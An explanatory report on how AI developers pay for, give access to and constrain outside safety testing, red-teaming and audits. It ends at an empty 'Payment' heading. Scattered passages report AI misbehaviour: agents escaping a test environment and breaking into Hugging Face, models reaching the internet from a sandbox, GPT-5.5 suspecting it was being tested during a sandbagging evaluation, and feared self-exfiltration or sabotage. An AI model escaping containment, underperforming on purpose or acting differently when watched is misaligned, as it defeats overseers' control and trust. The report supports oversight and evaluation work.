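# How AI developers pay for and resource outside safety testing, red-teaming and academic review

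## What is outside safety testing, and what does it need?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. These developers test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving its users. Most of that testing happens inside the company. In outside safety testing, organisations, government bodies and individuals who are not part of the developer examine its models or its claims about them.

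The case for outside testing rests largely on incentives. A company that wants to sell a model has a reason to find it safe, and colleagues who work closely together tend to share blind spots. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make both points in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and add that British and American government institutes have found safety problems in their tests that developers then fixed before release. The companies accept much of this. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), writes that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supply expertise that a developer lacks.

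### Who the outsiders are

Nonprofits do much of the best-known work. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, Transluce specialises in methods for examining a model's internals, and SecureBio tests for biological knowledge that someone could misuse. Firms such as Irregular, which tests hacking ability, also do this work. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), along with the European Union and seven others. Academics mostly study models that the public can already use. Developers also recruit individual specialists as freelancers for particular jobs.

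The field is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that it has a few hundred dedicated full-time staff, including over 100 technical people at UK AISI, between 21 and 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. Developers fill some of the gap by using individual experts. OpenAI reported that more than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o, its flagship model of 2024.

### Six kinds of work

In pre-release testing, the developer gives an outside evaluator access to a nearly finished model, and the evaluator runs its own tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a typical case from June 2026. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions and let SecureBio try several successive versions of the model. SecureBio ran four sets of difficult written questions and three sets of multi-step laboratory and programming tasks, and then its own biologists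 questioned the model by hand. The results usually appear in a passage of the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks. Sometimes, as here, the evaluator also publishes its own report. The testing often lasts only days and seldom more than a few weeks.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. When individual experts do it, the developer controls the process. OpenAI, for example, defines the scope, picks the experts, decides which models they can access and sets the format of their reports. The reports go to the company, which can turn the failures into new tests. The length of a campaign depends on its brief. OpenAI distinguishes red-teaming from expert probing, a less adversarial exercise in which specialists work through their own scenarios and then score how much the model would have helped a novice.

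A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid flaw that someone reports, so it has no fixed length, and it yields reproducible flaws one at a time. The terms can be narrow. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems in March, it accepted attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if they worked at least half the time. It left general jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, to occasional private campaigns.

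Some outsiders review the developer's evidence instead of running their own tests. This suits experiments that few others have the resources to repeat. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose internal parameters anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside reviewers spent several weeks on its methods and results and sent recommendations. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to some and gave reasons for rejecting others. METR did a similar review of an Anthropic risk report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose and why.

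An audit is wider than any of these. It checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, and it takes in security, internal use of models and the way in which managers decide on a release. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much confidence they give. The lowest covers one system and takes from a few weeks to a few months. The second takes months at least and includes interviews across the company. The third would run for years, and the fourth would watch continuously for deliberate deception; neither was feasible when they wrote, in January 2026. (Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with something like an employee's access, arrived only that September.)

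Academics can study released models without an invitation from the developer. They choose the question, set their own timetable and publish a paper. Nonprofits sometimes work this way too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists, among other exercises, tests of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which METR ran in 2025 with no company involvement. The drawback is that any harm this work uncovers may already have begun, because the models are already in use.

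### Testing is not auditing

People use these terms loosely. For example, METR, which began as ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tried out early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release in March 2023, and some people concluded that it had audited them. METR publicly denied this and described the work as informal pilots or research collaboration. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found and no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. It also lacked the access that a proper test requires. OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the GPT-4 work that the testers could not train the model further and never saw the final version.

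To a customer or a legislator, "audited" means that somebody checked the company and could have reported a failure. In 2023 no outsider had that role. The later review of Anthropic's sabotage report came closer, and Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits at the lowest level of their scale. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, which did the review, so the label comes partly from the reviewer's own staff.

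OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes a related distinction in its glossary. An evaluation is a single test or measurement, while an assessment is a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. An evaluator who runs an excellent evaluation may still be unable to make the assessment.

### Five things an evaluator needs

Outside testing needs money, model use and computing power, access, time, and legal permission. How much of each a tester needs depends on the job. Someone looking for flaws to earn a bounty can manage with an ordinary account and a promise that the company will not sue, while an auditor needs internal records.

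Funding for outside testing pays mainly for people, some of them scarce specialists such as virologists. Some evaluators accept money from developers, while others refuse it. Funding alone can't settle every question. Suppose a developer claims to have removed all material on certain pathogens from a model's training data, and a well-funded team checks the claim using only the public product. If the model answers none of the team's ten thousand questions, it may never have learned the material, it may have learned the material and later been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the questions. Doubling the team's budget would not reveal which explanation is correct, because the answer lies in the training data and the company's records.

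Model use is a separate cost, because modern tests have a model work for hours on long tasks. Developers charge for this by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. A small token budget can make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test on simulated computer networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even that result was only a lower bound on what the model could do. Some developers therefore let evaluators use their models for free. Evaluators also need secure computers to run the tests on. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that Irregular had misconfigured a test environment meant to be sealed off, and that models had reached the public internet from it.

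Access has more levels than the other resources that outside testing needs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes levels from black-box to white-box. The first three rows of the table follow that scheme. The last row comes from *Frontier AI Auditing*, where Brundage and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access.

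| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to questions; sometimes also versions without safeguards and the model's reasoning traces | Whether the model can do a dangerous task, and whether a refusal hides the ability |
| Grey-box | A partial view of the model's internal workings, or the chance to train it on the evaluator's own data | Abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out, with more exact estimates |
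| White-box | A full view of the model's internal workings | Hidden behaviour that question-and-answer testing can miss entirely |
| Internal records | Training data, logs, source code, documentation | Claims about training, safeguards and the developer's own tests |

Researchers don't agree on how to label types of access. Charnock and colleagues class access to a model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out on the way to an answer, as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues call it grey-box. A report that mentions only "black-box access" therefore leaves unclear whether testers could see reasoning traces.

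Small differences in access can change a test's result. One of SecureBio's tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol was to design genetic sequences that evade the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. The version with safeguards refused. A version without them usually found a way past one commercial screening program, though by a method that SecureBio judged inconvenient for a real attacker. If SecureBio had tested only the version with safeguards, it could not have told whether the model was able to do the task.

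Reasoning traces also matter because they can show signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that in 52% of the samples the traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in a comparison condition. The good behaviour might therefore not carry over to a setting the model believes is real.

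Evaluators need a company's internal records to answer some questions they can't answer by testing. For GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But the answers were still OpenAI's word, and an evaluator can learn more by reading the underlying files.

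How much of this an evaluator can use depends on time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with EU law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More recently, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model, cut down its plans to fit and then received four. In that time an evaluator can run its existing tests and catch obvious faults, but it can hardly design new tests or repeat the ones that broke. Longer windows have drawbacks too. They tie up the developer's staff and may delay a release, and a model can change so much in 20 days that the version tested is no longer the one on sale.

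Outside testers need two kinds of legal permission, the first of which is permission to test. Some research on how well a company catches misuse only works if the tester looks like an ordinary customer. For example, a tester might split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. Special access would invalidate the test, but testing without it breaks the terms of use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want "safe harbours", which protect good-faith researchers from legal consequences.

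The second thing outside testers need is permission to publish. Evaluators who see unreleased models sign non-disclosure agreements, and the developer may keep some control over the text. METR (2026) says at the start of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information before publication but does not let them remove results for being unfavourable.

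### The developer holds the keys

An evaluator can raise money from a donor or a government, but only the developer can give it an unreleased model or the records of how the company trained it. The developer also sets the release date, which determines how much time the evaluator has, and it often provides free use of the model and sometimes pays a fee. The developer therefore decides much of what the evaluator can see. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who hope to test the next model may feel pressure to soften their reports on the current one. They infer this from the incentives and do not measure how often it happens.

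A nonprofit or university that wants to test an unreleased model on its own account still has to ask the company. In September 2026, executives of six large technology companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but this has not yet changed the situation. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, goes further. It sets out how developers must give the Commission access to their models and how the Commission selects independent experts. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described the draft as covering a model's internal parameters and every level of access that the company's own employees have. But these powers belong to the Commission, not to outside testers acting on their own.

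## Who pays the organisations that test AI models?

Donors, governments, investors and the developers themselves all fund outside testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tries to trace this funding across the field. The researchers listed every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and matched each one to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68% were internal, meaning that the developer tested its own model, and about 166 were carried out by others.

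There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in different developers' model cards. Some of them take money from the developers whose models they help to test. A small set of foundations, companies and government bodies funds much of the work. Some overlap would arise even if funders picked evaluators at random, but the paper finds significantly more concentration than chance would produce. Funders may be following one another's judgement or listening to the same advisers, but the funding pattern doesn't show which.

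The 68% figure also counts evaluations rather than dollars, so a set of multiple-choice questions counts as much as a three-week investigation. Developers decide which evaluations to cite in a system card, so the figure covers only those they chose to report.

A more serious limit, which the paper acknowledges, is that the map contains only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it probably overstates the share that comes from philanthropy rather than commerce. Foundations often publish their grants. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*, for example, records a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo. Payments from developers are harder to see. In 2025 OpenAI published sample clauses from its agreements with outside testers, which treat the agreement's own terms as confidential. A tester who signs them can't reveal its fee without OpenAI's consent. Evaluators also keep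 some information private. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public to closely held, which apply to METR's funding and its relationships with developers as well as to technical information.

Several evaluators have started to narrow this gap by adopting AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. But Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR in September 2026 that transparency was "quite poor overall".

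The available figures describe different kinds of money. A grant is a gift for a specific purpose, and a commitment is a promise to give, sometimes over several years. An investor buys part of a company in the hope of profit. The table sorts some of the larger sums by kind. CNBC (2026) reported METR's income for 2024 and the investment in Vals AI, a start-up that builds tests of how well models do professional tasks. The other new figures come from METR's *Updates* page and from *Funders*, an itemised list published by Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

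| Recipient | Sum | Kind of money | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million | Contributions, from a tax filing | 2024 | CNBC |
| METR | About $71 million | Commitments | Six months to August 2026 | METR |
| Apollo | $2,178,700 | Grant | After an earlier grant of June 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million | Grant | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Vals AI | $40 million | Investment | August 2026 | CNBC |

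### Donations

METR is the best-known evaluator funded by donations. Its fundraising has clearly grown, but the increase CNBC describes, from $13.6 million in 2024 to $71 million, compares two different measures. The 2024 figure is what METR recorded as contributions in one year, while donors may pay the $71 million over several years. If they paid it evenly over three years, for example, METR would receive about $24 million a year, less than twice the 2024 figure.

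METR's first large institutional gift came through the Audacious Project, an initiative at the conference organisation TED that brings donors together to fund large projects. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), it raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by METR and the research organisation RAND to build and run tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR. Some of this money may already be included in the 2024 contributions, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

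The donors METR names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, UK AISI, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, so none are on the list. According to its *Featured Research* page, it also takes no compensation for assessing risk, whether it is testing a model or reviewing a developer's own risk report. In August 2026 two METR employees and a contractor reported on how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had asked them to do the work, but METR said it took no payment.

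METR's *Why donate?* says that METR also can't accept money given by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier appeal for funds, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees. Senior decision-makers could not give, but gifts from other staff at the companies METR tests could make up anything less than half of its funding.

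METR does accept free use of developers' models. It describes the free tokens as "significant" and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering, but puts no dollar value on them. Barnes wrote that several companies provided free access for research even when METR had no evaluation under way. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". So METR's statement that it takes no company money is true of cash, but the companies still cover part of the cost of its work. If one of them withdrew its free tokens, METR would have to pay for them or do less work.

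Donations leave an evaluator free to choose its own questions, which is METR's main argument for relying on them. But they take time to raise and may not last. In 2024 Apollo Research got much of its support from foundations and had, on average, enough cash to operate for about nine months. Its *18-month update* (2024) says that its leaders were spending so much time fundraising that their technical work and management suffered. They were still looking for donors who would commit to a seven-figure sum every year.

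Income can also vary widely from year to year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article on the newsletter site Substack, cites tax filings from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The fall may not mean that donors left, because charities can record a grant that covers several years as income in the year they win it. But Redwood's assets also fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years, so it was using some of its savings to cover its spending.

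Evaluators funded by donors can face very different risks if one donor stops giving. Epoch AI depends unusually heavily on Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Epoch lists nine grants from it since June 2022, totalling $47.8 million, or about 96% of all the donations for which the list gives an amount. The list leaves out gifts below $70,000. Coefficient Giving isn't among the donors METR names, though METR says it has many others.

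### Payment from developers

OpenAI says that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, through direct payment, API credits that cover the cost of using its models, or both. Some assessors decline, and OpenAI says that no payment ever depends on the results. It names METR, Apollo and Irregular as organisations that have published assessments of its models, but it doesn't say which of them took cash or how much. METR is publicly known to have declined. For Irregular, OpenAI's account shows only that the firm was offered compensation.

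Apollo charges for its work. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says that it generally asks those it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo's argument is that evaluation should grow into an established industry like others, and that people in such an industry get paid. It therefore relies on rules about the payment:

- It won't take work if the fee depends on the outcome.
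- It won't accept separate grants or investments from an organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

The ban on separate grants matters because a developer could otherwise pay Apollo a modest fee for a test and add a gift worth more than the contract. The rules do less about repeat business. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the test's result, the next contract may depend on whether the client was happy.

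It isn't clear how much of Apollo's income comes from developers. The 2024 update says that Apollo received both philanthropic money and income from commercial contracts with clients such as governments and frontier AI companies, but it doesn't give a breakdown. At the time, Apollo had partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and was starting new ones with Amazon and Microsoft, but a partnership doesn't necessarily involve a fee.

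Epoch AI gives more detail about its clients, though not about its prices. It developed FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, under an arrangement with OpenAI. In 2026 it did further work for OpenAI, including an audit of the benchmark's data. It has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and it ran a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Before accepting a project, Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes.

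Epoch's reason for charging is almost the opposite of METR's reason for refusing payment. Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, because at a lower price its donors would be subsidising the client. It puts any profit into its public research. By the same reasoning, METR's donors subsidise some very rich companies whenever METR investigates a problem at their request for free. METR could answer that its reports serve the public, which is what the donors are paying for. That answer is stronger for reports METR publishes in full than for advice only the developer sees.

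Large consulting firms that test AI models may also have other business with the developers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, would be its embedded evaluators. Anthropic said that it would fund the work directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses. NPR reported that neither company's press release addressed this as a possible conflict of interest. For a firm in Accenture's position, a harsh report might put at risk both the testing fee and the rest of its business with the developer.

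### Investors

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that outside evaluation needs "a viable business model". Some investors are betting that one will emerge. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year. The investors bought a share of the company rather than its services, and to earn a return they need Vals to find enough paying customers or a buyer. The money isn't specifically for safety testing, because Vals mostly measures how well models perform tasks in particular industries. Such tests help a bank or law firm choose a model, but they don't necessarily reveal whether the model would deceive its users.

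Apollo was funded by donors for years before it took investment. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The investment firm 50Y led its seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares. Apollo named nine other investors and said the round attracted more money than it wanted, but did not give a total. It said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that it would struggle to keep up as a nonprofit. The investment would fund products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents. Philanthropy would continue to fund some of its governance work and research.

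Apollo tried to limit investors' influence on its mission. It reserved one of its three board seats, and a further seat once the board reaches six, for directors independent of both Apollo and its funders. These directors may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Apollo also hired an outside firm to value the old nonprofit's intellectual property, and the new company bought it at that price. Otherwise, shareholders would have received for free what past donors had paid for. Apollo says it had told foundations all along that it might change from a nonprofit to a company.

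The new structure creates a conflict that a purely donor-funded evaluator doesn't have. Apollo is aiming its monitoring software first at companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, so a developer could buy it while Apollo was testing that developer's model. The norms Apollo published two months earlier address side grants and investments but don't mention product sales.

### Public money

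Governments pay for testing both by running their own institutes and by hiring outsiders. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, don't depend on fees from developers. OpenAI's account of its testing programme suggests that they don't receive any from OpenAI, since the company describes its work with the two institutes separately from the third-party assessments for which it offers compensation. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI doesn't directly say there whether it and the institutes pay each other or whether the institutes use its models for free.

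The British institute also pays other evaluators. It gave money to METR and, according to Apollo Research, contracted Apollo to develop tests for deception. Epoch's clients include the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses the institute, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder. The European AI Office bought technical advice from Epoch in 2026, in addition to its contract with METR.

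Public contracts give evaluators a customer that isn't selling the model under test, but they don't necessarily bring new evaluators into the field. The British institute and the European AI Office have turned to some of the same small organisations that developers use, which fits the recurring names in the ICML paper. Public and private funders also sometimes act together. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that a $10.9 million AI safety programme at the US National Science Foundation was a formal partnership with Open Philanthropy, so a researcher who appeared to have two sources of support would have depended on one joint programme.

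### Donors with ties to AI companies

A donor can have its own interests in a company whose models its grantees test. Critics point most directly to Coefficient Giving's connection to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the philanthropic vehicle of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It also reports that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president, and that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025.

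The article notes that none of this is secret and reports finding no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. It objects that nothing would prevent such influence. The tie could distort a safety test only if someone with a reason to protect Anthropic had a say in the grants, the evaluator sensed what the funder wanted, and the evaluator then softened its findings. The marriage and the job are reasons to ask about the first condition, but they are not evidence of the other two.

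Some of the article's wider claims are less reliable. It puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 at about $336 million, or 30 to 40% of all tracked funding in the field, but later gives the same figure for the organisation's spending on all causes since 2011. Both can't be right, so the percentage is not a reliable measure of Coefficient Giving's dominance. Epoch's own list of grants is better evidence, although it covers only one recipient. Coefficient Giving has itself conceded that the field has too few funders, in a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders".

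Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has a more direct financial tie. According to the article, he led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in May 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on their safety practices. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has given input on the ratings method. Anthropic consistently ranks first in those ratings. But SaferAI has also marked Anthropic down three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which is hard to reconcile with simple favouritism. The scores alone can't show whether SaferAI favours Anthropic, because Anthropic might rank first on merit.

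Tallinn also funds other evaluators. Epoch lists a $600,000 gift from him in January 2025 and $646,000 in 2026 under the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he backs. METR has received donations on the fund's recommendation. METR's notice to donors excludes employees of frontier AI companies but does not mention investors in them. An early investor may have far more to gain from a company's success than a junior employee does, so a rule based on employment can miss the larger conflicts of interest.

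Employees' wealth may soon make the boundary harder to enforce. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders promised to give away 80% of their wealth, without naming recipients. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that this could come to $37.8 billion, based on reported ownership stakes and the company's valuation at the time. METR's rule would stop the co-founders from giving to it directly while they work at Anthropic. It is less clear how the rule would apply if they gave to a pooled fund whose managers then chose to support METR without instruction from them.

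Evaluators can also have a financial stake in the industry. Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It argues that the gains would give it more to spend if AI advances fast, which is when its research would matter most. This makes sense as a hedge, but it also means Epoch benefits financially when investors are optimistic about AI. A single benchmark result is unlikely to change the portfolio's value by much.

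### Personal ties

METR disclosed in one of its reports that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies. It added that some people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff. Refusing payment does not remove such ties, which are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise to do the job will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

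Former employees of AI companies may also still own shares in those companies when they join a testing organisation. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that they often can't sell these shares for some time after leaving. Barnes, METR's founder and a former OpenAI employee, has written that she sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce real or apparent conflicts with METR's work.

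Apollo keeps anyone with such a conflict out of the evaluation. That is simple when a colleague can take over, but a small team may have only one specialist in the method a test requires. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs "required skills and potential bias" against each other, so it may decide that a researcher with a close friend at the company is still the best person for the job, and disclose the friendship in its report.

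## What terms do developers offer for testing a model before release?

OpenAI appears to have published more about its terms than the other large developers. In November 2025 it published a statement describing how it works with outside testers, including extracts from its contracts. In May 2026 it published a playbook recommending how testers should run and report their tests. Much of what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed comes from a questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute sends to AI companies for a report card on their safety practices.

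The latest edition of that report card, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July. Companies choose whether to answer, and their answers are self-reported. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that five companies took part in the December 2025 edition. Five also answered in mid-2026, after Meta joined and xAI dropped out.

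### Choosing the evaluator and the question

The developer decides whom to invite. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and the British and American government institutes. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its testers included civil society groups and companies with relevant expertise, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that the company did not name them. A year later, Google DeepMind named three testers for its Gemini 3.1 Pro model: Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said it checks each tester's independence, including whether the tester depends commercially on the company. Meta mentioned no outside testing for Llama 4 but named eight organisations for Muse Spark, its 2026 model, including Apollo, SecureBio and the consulting firm Deloitte.

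Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must find qualified independent evaluators to assess their models. They are exempt if they have already shown that a model is comparably safe, or if they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

OpenAI divides outside work into three forms, which give the tester different amounts of freedom. In an independent evaluation, the tester applies its own methods to an area of risk. For GPT-5, these areas included scheming, hacking, planning laboratory work and carrying out long tasks alone. The other two forms are narrower. In a methodology review, like the one for gpt-oss, outsiders comment on OpenAI's own experiment. In expert probing, specialists record their judgements in a survey.

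OpenAI hopes to use methodology reviews more widely where outsiders can't practically run a test themselves. But the reviewers start from an experiment OpenAI designed, and they may have no way to find a danger the experiment wasn't set up to detect.

Google DeepMind divided the work differently for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside testers chose their own methods, then gave DeepMind their analyses and raw data. DeepMind's own staff made the final judgment of how severe the harms were and wrote the reports.

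In the playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state exactly what claim a test is meant to support. A test might show the most that a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. These claims call for different set-ups, because a model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on simulated hacking tasks when the harness condensed its earlier work and kept the relevant parts, so an evaluator who left out that feature would have underestimated the model.

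OpenAI therefore advises evaluators on how to get the strongest performance from its models. It also asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding-agent software. A better harness can reveal more dangerous abilities, so the request doesn't simply serve a wish to look safe, but it does mean that the company under test is advising on how to run the test. OpenAI accepts that evaluators comparing several developers need to use the same set-up for all of them, and it cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete as a proper use of a fixed set-up.

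### Signing the confidentiality agreement

Before it shares anything secret, OpenAI has its testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the extracts it has published, confidential information includes OpenAI's technology and business and the tester's own work product. The tester may use that work for research or teaching, but only on three conditions:

- The use is not commercial.
- It reveals none of OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand.
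- OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing before publication.

A "non-public model" is any version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released by the time the tester wants to publish, and its outputs are confidential too. Suppose a tester finds that a version without safeguards gives good advice on making a pathogen, and OpenAI then releases the model with safeguards. Under the extract's wording, the tester's results remain confidential after the launch because OpenAI never released the version that produced them.

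Another extract, which seems to come from a separate agreement for researchers, has less restrictive terms. Confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets. Researchers also don't need approval to publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a model. OpenAI calls the extracts illustrative and doesn't say which evaluators have signed which terms.

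In October 2026 Reuters reported seeing a contract with a similar restriction, which can bar an evaluator from including confidential information in a report without the developer's consent. Reuters didn't say whose contract it was, but reported that AI companies already use this language in some agreements with evaluators.

To keep these promises, METR lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what an unreleased model writes, and staff refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also restricts what staff say about developers in general. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks some component, but except in official statements they should avoid saying that no company has a model close to doing a certain task, because even a denial could reveal what METR has seen. An evaluator's staff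 are among the few outsiders who know unreleased models well, and this knowledge limits what they can contribute to public debate.

### Access to the model

OpenAI says that by default it gives testers the model it intends to release, and that it gives more access when it thinks a test requires it. For GPT-5.5, the deepest access was to a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. Testers also got early versions and the final candidates for release. The UK AI Security Institute received prototype safeguards, OpenAI's policy on biological content and the design of the system that monitors users' requests.

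For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, its raw reasoning and a version without guardrails. It also provided a guide to setting up Codex, along with updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

Meta also reported giving helpful-only access. Google DeepMind reported giving testers less access to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It switched off the filters relevant to each tester's field but did not provide a helpful-only version, so the model could still refuse requests because of its training. None of the three reported letting testers train the model further or inspect its internal workings directly, but the EU code gives a model's internal activity as an example of what adequate access may include.

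All three developers gave testers higher usage limits than ordinary customers had. DeepMind said it adjusted the limits to the tester's needs, and both DeepMind and OpenAI said the limits could depend on what was technically feasible.

Evaluators also have confidential material, chiefly their test questions. If a developer kept the questions and they ended up in a later model's training data, that model could score well by remembering the answers. Google DeepMind says it doesn't log what testers send or receive, though some testers agree to share it. OpenAI offers not to retain the data if a tester asks, but says this isn't always technically possible before release. Signatories of the EU code may not undermine a test by storing or analysing its data without the evaluator's express permission.

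### The testing period

OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access any tester had to GPT-5.5 was more than two weeks but no more than three. Google DeepMind reported the same range for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it had given at least one tester between three and five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both recent figures are below the EU code's 20 business days, or four weeks. Because they are maximums, other testers may have had much less time.

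A developer may start using a model widely inside the company before outside testing ends. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed developers about this, OpenAI said its outside tests finished after broad internal use began, and Meta said its tests finished before. OpenAI's testers could therefore still influence the public release, but not the decision to let many of its staff use the model. OpenAI acknowledged in the same survey that internal use can itself be risky once a model is good at hacking, because the model might try to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research.

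A developer may also change the model after testing it. Google DeepMind said it made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety tests and did not mention them in the summary it published with the model. Anthropic and Meta said they released the same version they had tested. OpenAI gives testers both early versions and release candidates, so they can check whether an early finding still holds.

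### Payment

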